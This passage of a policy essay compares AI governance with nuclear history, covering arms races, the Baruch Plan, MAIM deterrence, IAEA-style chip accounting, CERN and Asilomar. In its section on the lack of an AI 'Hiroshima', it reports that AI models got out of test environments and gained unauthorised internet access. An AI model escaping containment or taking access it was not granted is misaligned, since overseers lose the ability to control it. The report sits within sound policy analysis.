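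Szilard had only persuasion to work with, but even the Manhattan Project, with the powers of a government at war, failed to prevent leaks. Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union detailed information, as Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) recounts, and Stalin had authorised his own project as early as 1942.

According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) concludes from this that if people put off work on AI safety until powerful AI is almost here, as some would, the leading project would have hardly any time for it. He reasons that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, key ideas would leak about as fast as they did in the 1940s, and rival teams would stay close behind.

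This warning applies to AI companies if the causes of the leaks are present there too, which they probably are. A theft from one could also do more harm. Soviet scientists who received a stolen bomb design still had to produce the plutonium, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has a finished system and needs only the chips to run it. However, the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb within a few years without any spies, so even perfect secrecy would not have delayed it for long.

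The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, from August 1945 to August 1949, but there is now evidence from AI itself about how long a leading project stays ahead. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos, its model that is especially good at finding software flaws, within 6 to 18 months. He thinks an OpenAI model may already have done so. *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, puts the best Chinese models only a few months behind the best American ones. Ord's conclusion looks right, and these figures are better evidence for it than the case of Klaus Fuchs.

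Secrecy can also do harm. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in their study of the 1940s, argue that it can badly damage deliberation inside an organisation and destroy the trust that cooperation requires. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether there is a race at all. In 1957 the US Air Force predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The forecast was wrong. According to *Are you really in a race?*, Soviet leaders decided against a build-up in 1958, and the United States had sped up a dangerous development on its own.

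Some writers suspect that Washington is repeating this mistake with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies promoted the idea of a race while seeking government contracts and lighter regulation. The Foreign Policy article suggests that Beijing may instead be racing to spread AI through its economy. A Chinese plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, though it is unclear exactly what those percentages measure. But the parallel with Germany is weak, because Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project, whereas Chinese laboratories release models that come close to the American ones, whatever their government's priorities.

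### International control

Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, Freda Kirchwey, the editor of The Nation, wrote in an editorial titled "One World or None" that humanity would sooner or later destroy itself unless a strong international body took control of the bomb. The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New* compares her editorial with the AI warnings of 2026. Governments took such ideas seriously for a few years. Zaidi and Dafoe describe 1944 to 1951 as a rare period when the shock of the bomb and a sense of crisis led people to consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive.

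The most detailed proposal was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which a committee wrote for the American government in 1946. Countries would hand the technology over to an international organisation, which would control the raw materials and be the only body allowed to carry out dangerous nuclear activities. The financier Bernard Baruch then presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. Under this plan, the United States would have given up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union rejected it.

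Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in Hatz's summary, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent. The lesson for AI is that a country that is behind will not see a plan as fair if it locks in another country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe list several causes of the plan's failure: growing Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, too much secrecy, and political manoeuvring in Washington. A more generous plan might have worked if the terms were the problem, but not if Stalin would have rejected any plan from Washington, and one failure is not enough to tell which was true.

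The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that it became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that they shared an interest in stopping other countries from getting the weapons. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would look like.

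Ferguson, writing for the Hoover Institution's History Working Group, thinks the United States and China should not wait that long. He compares the present with 1945 to 1949 because the United States had Mythos for at least six months while China had nothing like it. He fears that China might respond by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, and with them the supply of advanced chips. He proposes détente, like the easing of tension between the superpowers in the 1970s. The two countries would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to keep models at Mythos's level from spreading, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons.

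Ferguson acknowledges the problem that Soviet leaders were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up. He argues that China should negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it chose to build a bomb. Ferguson answers that Harry Truman's administration showed a restraint that today's American leaders lack. That lack of restraint might make Chinese leaders keener on an agreement, but it might equally make them doubt that Washington would keep one. Judging by Ferguson's own history, China is more likely to try to catch up first.

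Even willing partners might find it hard to help each other. Ding (2024), another of the works in Hatz's review, studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. The same is probably true of AI, because explaining in detail how to control a powerful AI system may well require explaining how the system works.

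In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies asked for a slowdown. On 12 September, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised independent auditors permanent access to his company's systems. Altman agreed within an hour, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". President Donald Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there.

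In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth thinks Beijing believes it cannot ease off without losing while it is slightly behind. This is his interpretation of Chinese interests, not a Chinese statement, but it fits the lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues draw from the Baruch Plan. So does Anthropic's advice, published in May and quoted by Ferguson, that American policymakers should aim "to lock in a 12-24 month lead". A Chinese official who had read this could easily see a later call for everyone to slow down as a way to preserve that lead.

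The September 2026 appeal differs from the 1946 offer in two large ways, though. First, the United States government made the offer in 1946, and the Soviet Union refused it. In 2026 American companies made the appeal and their own president dismissed it, so Beijing had no government proposal to accept or reject. Second, the Baruch Plan would have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb, whereas a slowdown by American companies alone would give Chinese companies time to catch up. Whether Beijing had reason to welcome the appeal therefore depended on whether China was supposed to slow down too, and on whether the United States would keep restricting its supply of chips. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent, and harder, than designing international frameworks, and Trump's reply supports their argument.

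### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), neither of two nuclear powers dares to attack because the other would respond in kind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes an AI version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

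Their argument starts with a state that rushes to build superintelligence first. Either it loses control of the system, which endangers every country, or it keeps control and can dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed. They can do so in ways that range from covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. A state that understands this will not make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position. To keep it stable, they recommend that states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

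| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| act to deter | a nuclear attack | a bid for sole control of superintelligence |
| threat | a nuclear attack in return | sabotage of the project |
| moment to respond | after the attack | before the project succeeds |
| what a rival must detect | incoming weapons | how close the project is to success |
| what keeps the threat credible | weapons that survive a first strike | continued access to the other side's computers |

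Experts at the RAND Corporation dispute the last two rows of the right-hand column. According to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025), they think MAIM depends on optimistic assumptions. Because of cloud computing, a project is unlikely to sit in one place that an enemy can knock out. Countries also found it hard to tell how far their rivals had got even with nuclear weapons, which should be easier to observe than software. The proposal for more openness about data centres is meant to help with this, but states would have to show their most valuable project to the rivals threatening to sabotage it.

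A deeper problem is that MAIM has no equivalent of second-strike capability, which the security scholar Sam Winter-Levy, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, calls the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. A state with this capability can suffer a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one, so it can wait to see whether a warning is false before it responds. Under MAIM, sabotage has to come before the rival's project succeeds. Once a rival has superintelligence it may be too late, and Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves suggest that such a system might locate the submarines on which a second strike depends. Each side therefore has reason to act early and on poor information, which makes MAD's record of stability weak evidence that MAIM would be stable.

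Defenders of MAIM could reply that its threat is more believable than a nuclear one, because a state can sabotage a rival's training run without committing suicide. Henry Kissinger objected in 1957 to relying on all-out nuclear war because carrying out that threat would be suicidal. But MAIM's threat is also less frightening, since a state that loses a training run loses money and some months, and can try again. States would probably sabotage each other often, and some of that sabotage could lead to war.

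Attempts to stop a rival from getting the bomb are better source cases for MAIM. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention some. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but neither attack happened. Israeli air strikes did destroy the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Syria, according to a Foreign Affairs article that appears in Russian translation as Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*. In these few cases, the attacks that took place were on much weaker countries, and the great powers did not attack each other. MAIM requires the United States and China to credibly threaten each other with the kind of attack that great powers have so far decided against.

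Kluth thinks even the familiar images of the Cold War may be too comforting. In 1953 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the work at Los Alamos, compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Kluth accepts that rivals who face such a choice repeatedly can settle into stable deterrence, as the superpowers did. For AI he prefers an image from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two enemies stand in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither can credibly threaten to light one, but either can raise the risk of an accidental fire. The image conveys a fear vividly, but to show that it fits AI, Kluth relies on how fast the technology is changing, which can be established without nuclear history.

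### Four differences and how much they matter

Advocates of the comparison usually point out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter greatly to the balance of power, and could cause harm on a global scale. Nobody seriously disputes these similarities, and the debate is about four differences.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI policy should not be based on the nuclear analogy, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy and gives rise to further inventions. Most of the scholars in Hatz's review accept part of this argument. They agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, though competition over its military uses could become one. The objection works against rules for all of AI, but it is weaker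 against rules that cover only a few of the most capable systems and leave the rest of the economy alone.

Nuclear policy also had to separate peaceful uses from dangerous ones. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" plan offered countries nuclear technology if they agreed not to make weapons with it. O'Keefe (2024) has proposed a similar plan for AI, "Chips for Peace", with regulation at home, shared benefits, and limits on supplies to countries that stay out. But while inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched enough for a bomb, no such measurement separates a peaceful AI model from a dangerous one. The AI model Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls run on. That discovery can be used to repair the system or to crash it.

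The second difference is that AI is software. According to the Foreign Affairs article, governments can track nuclear materials far more easily than the components of AI. A Romanian summary of it, Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. The usual reply is that governments can control chips instead. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in Hatz's account, argue that chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can control them in ways they cannot control data or algorithms. Baker (2023) thinks checking compliance with an AI treaty could become no harder than checking some past nuclear agreements, if the checks concentrate on hardware and governments develop the methods in good time.

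Sastry and colleagues also explain the limits of comparing chips to uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controlling the hardware that trained a model achieves much less once somebody releases the model's weights. The reply therefore holds for decisions about who can train the largest models, but not for models already in circulation.

The third difference is that AI companies release their models to the public. Gibbons quotes the Foreign Affairs article's remark that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to releasing a powerful and improvable capability for anyone to use. She still finds the comparison helpful in one respect, because the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model, much as an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. Any harm from the release would come later, through what other people do with the model.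 Unlike the other differences, this one depends on what companies choose to do. Ferguson wants them to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and says they should never have sold them as chatbots. If companies did as he asks, AI would become more like nuclear technology, and policies from the nuclear era would fit it better.

The last difference is that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. According to the Foreign Affairs article, reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that their models had got out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet caused alarm in Washington. But the article argues that these incidents are unlikely to produce lasting pressure for oversight, because they are remote from most people's lives and have not done large-scale damage.

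That may be right about public pressure, but it overstates what Hiroshima achieved. Although the bombing won a hearing for international control, the Baruch Plan still failed. According to Windows on Theory, Stalin already knew about the American project, and the use of the bomb led him to expand his own massively, an effect that nobody hoping for a warning shot should want. An AI disaster might work differently. Hiroshima showed a weapon doing what its makers intended, which gave rivals a reason to want one. If an AI system caused a catastrophe because its makers had lost control of it, rivals would have less reason to copy them. A successful AI attack by one state on another would be closer to Hiroshima, and would probably make everyone develop AI faster.

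### Nuclear winter

*Today's AI Threat*, published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to equating AI with the sudden, extreme effects of a nuclear attack, warning that doing so without much thought could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous moments of the arms race. It suggests instead that the threat from AI today is more like nuclear winter, the long, worldwide cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked the sunlight.

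Comparing AI risk to nuclear winter is useful as framing because it draws attention to harms that build up slowly and spread far from their source, such as a gradual loss of reliable information. Someone expecting an explosion could miss these. The comparison does not help with forecasting, because nuclear winter is known from climate models and has never happened, so there is no outcome from which to draw conclusions about AI. It also fits some dangers much better than others. If a capable system escaped its makers' control, events might move much faster than the climate changes.

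### Whether nuclear control worked

All the proposals to copy the nuclear order assume that it succeeded, and some evidence supports this. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy predicted that between 15 and 25 states would have nuclear weapons within a decade. Today nine do, and no country has used one in war since 1945.

The Foreign Affairs article argues that treaties and inspectors get too much credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, which combined promises of protection with threats to withdraw it. Sweden and Switzerland stopped because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies, and South Africa dismantled six finished warheads as apartheid was ending. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all built the bomb because they were determined to have it and could withstand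 outside pressure. An "IAEA for AI" would not by itself supply most of what restrained the other countries. High costs may deter some countries from training the largest models, but an inspectorate cannot guarantee the security of those that hold back. The United States would have to decide separately whether to protect allies that did so.

Luck may also help explain the absence of nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. The superpowers set up their hotline the following year and signed the NPT in 1968, so neither arrangement helped prevent a war in 1962. Anyone who recommends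 similar arrangements for AI needs evidence that these ones prevented wars in later decades, which is much harder to find than the number of years without one.

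## Which organisational traits an analogue must share

Many of the conclusions people draw from the past are about organisations, such as whether a project's leaders could call it off, whether inspectors would catch cheating, or whether scientists would keep a promise to hold back. For these conclusions, how people organised the work matters at least as much as what they were making. Arguments about the nuclear comparison, however, usually focus on the technology, such as whether software spreads in ways that uranium cannot.

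A past organisation supports a conclusion about AI only if the traits that produced its outcome are also present in the AI case. The scientists who designed the atomic bomb lived behind a fence in New Mexico and had no modern computers, but neither fact explains why President Roosevelt could have cancelled their work. Showing that nobody has the authority to cancel AI refutes one use of the comparison but may not affect others, because each conclusion depends on its own causes.

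### Five traits

An organisational trait is a feature of how a group or project is run. Five of them settle most of the conclusions that people carry over to AI:

- command: who gives the orders, and whether any one person or body can stop the work
- money: who pays, and who would lose if the work ended
- membership: who belongs, and who stands outside and can carry on regardless
- input: whether the work needs something scarce that others can count or withhold
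- inspection: who can look inside, and what they can do to those who break the rules

The traits interact. A commander who can stop a project may not want to if too many livelihoods depend on it. A promise among members achieves little if outsiders can do the same work. Control over an input can make up for a lack of command, since a government that can't order a foreign laboratory to close may still be able to deny it uranium.

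The table applies the five traits to the leading AI companies and to four past cases: the Manhattan Project, the IAEA's nuclear inspections, CERN (the European laboratory for particle physics) and Asilomar, the 1975 conference in California where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

| | Manhattan Project | IAEA | CERN | Asilomar | AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
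| command | one general, under the president | a board of states that cannot give orders to other states | a council of member states | scientists advised, the funder decided | each company's leaders; nobody over all of them |
| money | one government, no investors | governments | governments, no product | mostly public grants | investors, lenders, customers |
| membership | closed; rival states outside | most states, with the nuclear powers largely exempt | member states and visiting scientists | few laboratories; companies outside | rival companies in rival countries |
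| input | uranium and plutonium | uranium and plutonium | a machine too costly for most countries | grants | chips, though anyone can copy a finished model |
| inspection | the army | inspectors, who can report a state to the UN | its own council and panels | local committees; the funder could withdraw money | mostly the companies and evaluators they invite |

### The Manhattan Project

The army put Leslie Groves in charge of building the bomb in September 1942, and he answered to the secretary of war and the president. The government paid the full cost, about $2 billion. Private companies did much of the construction, but a commentary in the South China Morning Post argues that the state owned the project even though companies such as Chrysler and DuPont worked on it. DuPont had little at stake, since it asked only for its costs and a fee of one dollar to build and run the plutonium works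 at Hanford. Shareholders would not have lost a fortune if Roosevelt had cancelled the project.

Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, finds the opposite arrangement in AI, where the main actors, intellectual property and investment are all private. A commentary in Mint goes further and calls the two projects "polar opposites", because the American government started the atomic project, oversaw it and controlled the technology afterwards. That is too sweeping, because state control affects who could stop the work but has little to do with the leaks that Toby Ord worries about. Soviet spies would have been just as interested in the bomb if a private company had owned it.

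Anthropic is now the best-documented AI company, because it had to describe its ownership before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1* (2026) sets out an unusual structure. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the directors. The seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The company must also balance profit against a stated public purpose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, this structure insulates Anthropic from investor pressure, so shareholders could not simply vote out leaders who decided to slow down.

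Anthropic still faces financial pressure. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $107 billion at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. Part of that came from a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and index-tracking funds may buy up to 30 per cent of the publicly offered shares by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, against $131 billion in hand. The founders can outvote their shareholders, but they will still need revenue or new capital to meet those commitments. Mowshowitz also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Anthropic's leaders can therefore stop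 their own company, but no one in the industry can make all the others stop. Governments could do so by law, but President Trump has shown no wish to.

The AI industry as a whole is spending on a far larger scale than the Manhattan Project did. Mint's *AI revenues are growing fast, but not fast enough* reports that America's biggest technology companies will put $900 billion into infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and have borrowed more than $400 billion this year. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on data centres for AI will average 3.63 per cent of national output a year from 2025 to 2032. Spending on railways averaged 2.24 per cent a year between 1870 and 1890. The Manhattan Project's total of $2 billion was a little under 1 per cent of American output in 1945, so the AI build-out would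 take about four times that share in an average year.

### Tooze's argument from political economy

In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) argues against comparing the present to the Manhattan Project because the two differ in "political economy". He writes that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" fuel today's dangerous technology. He repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. According to the social media post he reproduces, halting the AI boom in 2026 would bring down the American economy, so nobody has any incentive to slow down.

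Tooze's Financial Times column explains how this came about. After the Cold War, research spending moved from the state to private companies. Technology companies at first paid for AI from their large cash reserves, but as the race grew more expensive they raised money on Wall Street. Private funding also affects whether people believe developers' warnings. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risk and asked for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of wanting regulation that would protect their market position. Nobody could have suspected Oppenheimer of this, because he had no financial stake in the bomb.

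Tooze is right that money makes AI harder to stop, but the remark about a crash does not distinguish between abandoning the whole build-out and pausing the training of more capable models. Abandoning the build-out would leave lenders with half-finished data centres and no way to recover their money. During a pause, companies could keep selling their existing models. Claude models already on the market brought in most of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Share prices depend on hopes for later models, so investors would still lose a great deal in a long pause, though probably much less than in a collapse.

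The Manhattan Project was also harder to stop than the contrast implies. It had a single command and no investors, so stopping was possible, but nobody in command wanted to. The Diff, summarising a history by Brian Potter, reports that the project's leaders were keen not to have wasted unprecedented sums on something that contributed nothing to the war. The project had started for fear of a German bomb, but when it became clear late in 1944 that Germany was not building one, only one physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience. Work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

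Tooze's own column contains a better nuclear precedent for commercial pressure. It cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996. Much of that went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed so that it would keep spending. But even these contractors had only one customer, which could cancel an order, while AI companies sell to millions of people and firms.

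AI development also depends on investors, who can slow it by withholding money. The Manhattan Project had no such check, because Groves did not have to raise money from private lenders. Mint reports that shares in the biggest AI companies fell by 15 per cent between their June peak and late July 2026. If lenders lost confidence, the build-out would slow whatever governments wanted. But relying on lenders would be a poor safety measure, because they respond to the prospect of losing money, and a dangerous system may be very profitable.

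Tooze also complains that people choose historical analogies because they end reassuringly. The nuclear arms race is a comforting model if one remembers that governments managed it but forgets how close they came to failing. This seems true of the White House, which has linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project. It is less true of people who compare AI with the bomb because they fear extinction.

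The Manhattan Project therefore supports a modest warning, that a large project can outlive the reason for starting it. Sunk costs and the ambitions of the people in charge kept the project going, and AI development has both of these traits. The project gives no support to the idea that somebody will be able to call AI off if it becomes too dangerous.

Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* also draws the lesson that scientists have considerable influence and agency. Scientists helped to start the bomb project, but they had little say in how it ended. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing the surrender terms and giving it a chance to accept them. Groves delayed the petition, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. AI researchers may well have more influence, since they can publish their objections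 or leave for a competitor. If they do, the evidence comes from the labour market for AI researchers and not from the Manhattan Project, which suggests that scientists lack such influence.

Some people want to put AI under a single command, which it now lacks. *The Project*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicts that the leading American laboratories will merge under government direction. He argues that only the government can provide a "sane chain of command", and that without it company heads would hold something like a nuclear button. Such a merger would make the Manhattan Project a much better guide to AI. It isn't inevitable, because many technologies with military uses have stayed in private hands. It would also create a new danger by putting the strongest systems under one person. As Gibbons notes, polls find most Americans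 uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

### The IAEA and the counting of material

IAEA safeguards resemble an audit of a warehouse. A country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors measure the material, check the records, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. For each site they work out the material unaccounted for:

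opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30. It should have 110 left. If inspectors find 104, they have to explain the missing 6, some of which may be measurement error.

To judge whether a loss matters, the agency compares it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or the amount of highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium within about a month, before anyone could turn it into a weapon.

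Counting plutonium limits the number of weapons because each bomb contains its own, so ten bombs need roughly ten times as much as one. Plutonium is also hard to make without a large plant.

Chips share some of these traits. Few companies make advanced chips, and the sites that use them in bulk are hard to hide. McWilliams (2026) reports in *The economics of the AI boom are actually quite old-fashioned* that a very large data centre campus draws as much electricity as about 650,000 houses and covers 700 to 1,100 acres. A site that size is conspicuous even though chips give off no radiation.

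An inspectorate could define a significant quantity of chips. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it averages 40 per cent of that in practice, one chip would do about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, and a developer would need about 32,000 chips to reach the threshold in that time.

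Unlike the 8 kilograms of plutonium, however, this number is not fixed. A developer willing to wait a year could manage with about 8,000 chips. If researchers every year halved the computing needed, then after three years 4,000 chips would be enough to train an equally capable model in the original 90 days. The inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit, which would then cover more and more ordinary businesses.

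The more serious difference is that a model does not contain the chips that trained it. Inspectors could account for every chip in the country and still not know that somebody had copied a model's weights. Counting chips would still help in one way, because a thief would need a great many of them to run the copy at scale.

The IAEA's record on membership and enforcement is also weaker than talk of an "IAEA for AI" suggests. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at civilian sites they put forward, so the agency has never controlled their weapons. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors were visiting, and the agency afterwards sought wider access to undeclared sites. In North Korea, inspectors had found signs by 1992 that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted, and the agency reported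 this to the UN Security Council in 1993. North Korea nevertheless announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

So an outside body could probably keep track of large stocks of chips, if governments let it in, and report when many went missing. The IAEA's history doesn't show that such a body could find out who has a dangerous model. It also doesn't show that one could restrain the United States and China, as most people who propose an IAEA for AI would need it to.

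Hatz describes two proposals for getting around these limits. Hickey (2024) draws on the 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet medium-range missiles, and argues for making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart so that compliance with a later agreement could be verified. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) propose "NPT+", which would let a limited number of countries have advanced AI in return for following norms on its use and sharing the benefits with everyone else. NPT+ would need less intrusive monitoring, but it would also divide the world into countries with the technology and countries without it, a common complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

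### CERN

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 to do research that none of them could easily afford alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the council. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

People who want a "CERN for AI" usually hope for CERN's combination of public money, shared machines and open science. Part of this carries over, because AI research needs expensive equipment and governments can pool money for computers as they did for particle accelerators. But a budget like CERN's, which is well under $2 billion a year, would only buy computers that are modest by the industry's standards. American technology companies are spending hundreds of times that amount.

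Openness is harder to transfer. CERN's members can agree to publish everything because nobody loses by it. No government or company could have sold the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, for example, or used it against a neighbour. A finding that makes AI systems more capable is worth billions to a company and may also help criminals. Publishing such findings would spread the danger, but to keep them secret, a joint laboratory would have to decide which members could see what, a dispute that CERN has mostly avoided.

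A CERN for AI would work best on research that its members can safely share, such as methods for measuring how often models deceive their users. Some safety research would reveal too much to qualify. CERN never had a commercial rival, so its history doesn't show how AI companies would react to a public laboratory, and its success is no reason to think that one would slow them down.

Membership of CERN has depended on politics even though its research is not secret. CERN worked with Soviet scientists during the Cold War, but it ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. An AI laboratory that included both the United States and China would have to withstand much stronger suspicions in each country about what the other was learning.

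### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar and agreed to replace the pause with precautions matched to each experiment's risk. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

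The pause held for about seven months without a law because few laboratories could do the experiments, their leaders knew one another, and nobody had a product to lose. The precautions lasted for years because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made them conditions of its grants in 1976, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its funding. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried a genetic treatment on two patients abroad in 1980 without the approval he needed, he lost research grants.

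AI companies have none of the traits that made the pause hold. They are spending borrowed money to beat one another, and other developers could continue if the leaders stopped. The analogy had a small trial in January 2017, when AI researchers met at Asilomar and drew up 23 principles, including one that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Several people who led or later led AI companies signed. The venue was the same and the intentions were probably similar, but no funder held the signatories to the principles, and the race went ahead.

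The NIH rules are a more promising model, because they depended on the power to withhold something laboratories needed. Governments could attach similar conditions to public research grants and to their AI purchases. Suppliers of chips and computing could do more, since no leading company can work without them, but their interests differ from the NIH's, which gained nothing when a laboratory cloned genes faster. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft sell chips or computing to AI companies, and have now bought shares in one of them.

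The NIH guidelines that followed Asilomar bound universities that took NIH grants, but not private companies. Genentech, the first big company to use recombinant DNA, had started a few months before the guidelines appeared. While Congress was considering laws that might have been stricter, most companies said they would comply with the guidelines. The threat of legislation may have given companies a reason to comply, as grants did for universities. If so, it is the part of the case most relevant to AI.

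According to Hatz, many scholars now want to combine functions from several institutions instead of copying one. Each borrowed function still depends on the traits that made it work in the original institution. An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA needs something it can count, as the IAEA counts nuclear material, and a rule-maker modelled on the NIH needs something it can withhold from those who break its rules, as the NIH can withhold research funding.

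### Whether the list can produce any verdict

A sceptic might say that five traits leave too much room for choice. No two organisations share all five, so an opponent of a comparison can always call a missing trait essential, while a supporter can point to one that matches. For example, a supporter of a CERN for AI can accurately cite the cost of the machines, and an opponent can accurately cite the lack of a product.

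The remedy is for writers to state, before looking at AI, what happened in the past case, which trait produced it, and what would have happened without that trait. Other people can then check this causal claim against cases unrelated to AI. One such claim is that a government can stop a costly scientific project when no private fortunes depend on it. Events in 1993 supported this claim, when the American Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, after about $2 billion had been spent and miles of tunnel dug. The decision to carry on with the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat doesn't refute the claim, but it shows that a government able to stop may choose not to.

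Once a writer has named the trait that caused a historical outcome, they can't quietly substitute another when AI turns out to lack it. Anyone who believes that the Asilomar pause held because scientists were sincerely worried should have expected the people who were sincerely worried about AI in 2017 to restrain one another. That didn't happen. They can still revise their explanation, but readers will be able to see the change.

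A writer who states the cause first can still get it wrong. Historians can disagree for decades about why an event turned out as it did, and the Asilomar rules may have lasted partly because the feared accidents never happened and the NIH kept relaxing them. A writer who already knows how AI companies work can also pick a cause that supports the verdict they want. One protection is to take the explanation from histories written before the argument about AI began, by people with no stake in its outcome.

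## Electricity and the Industrial Revolution as analogues

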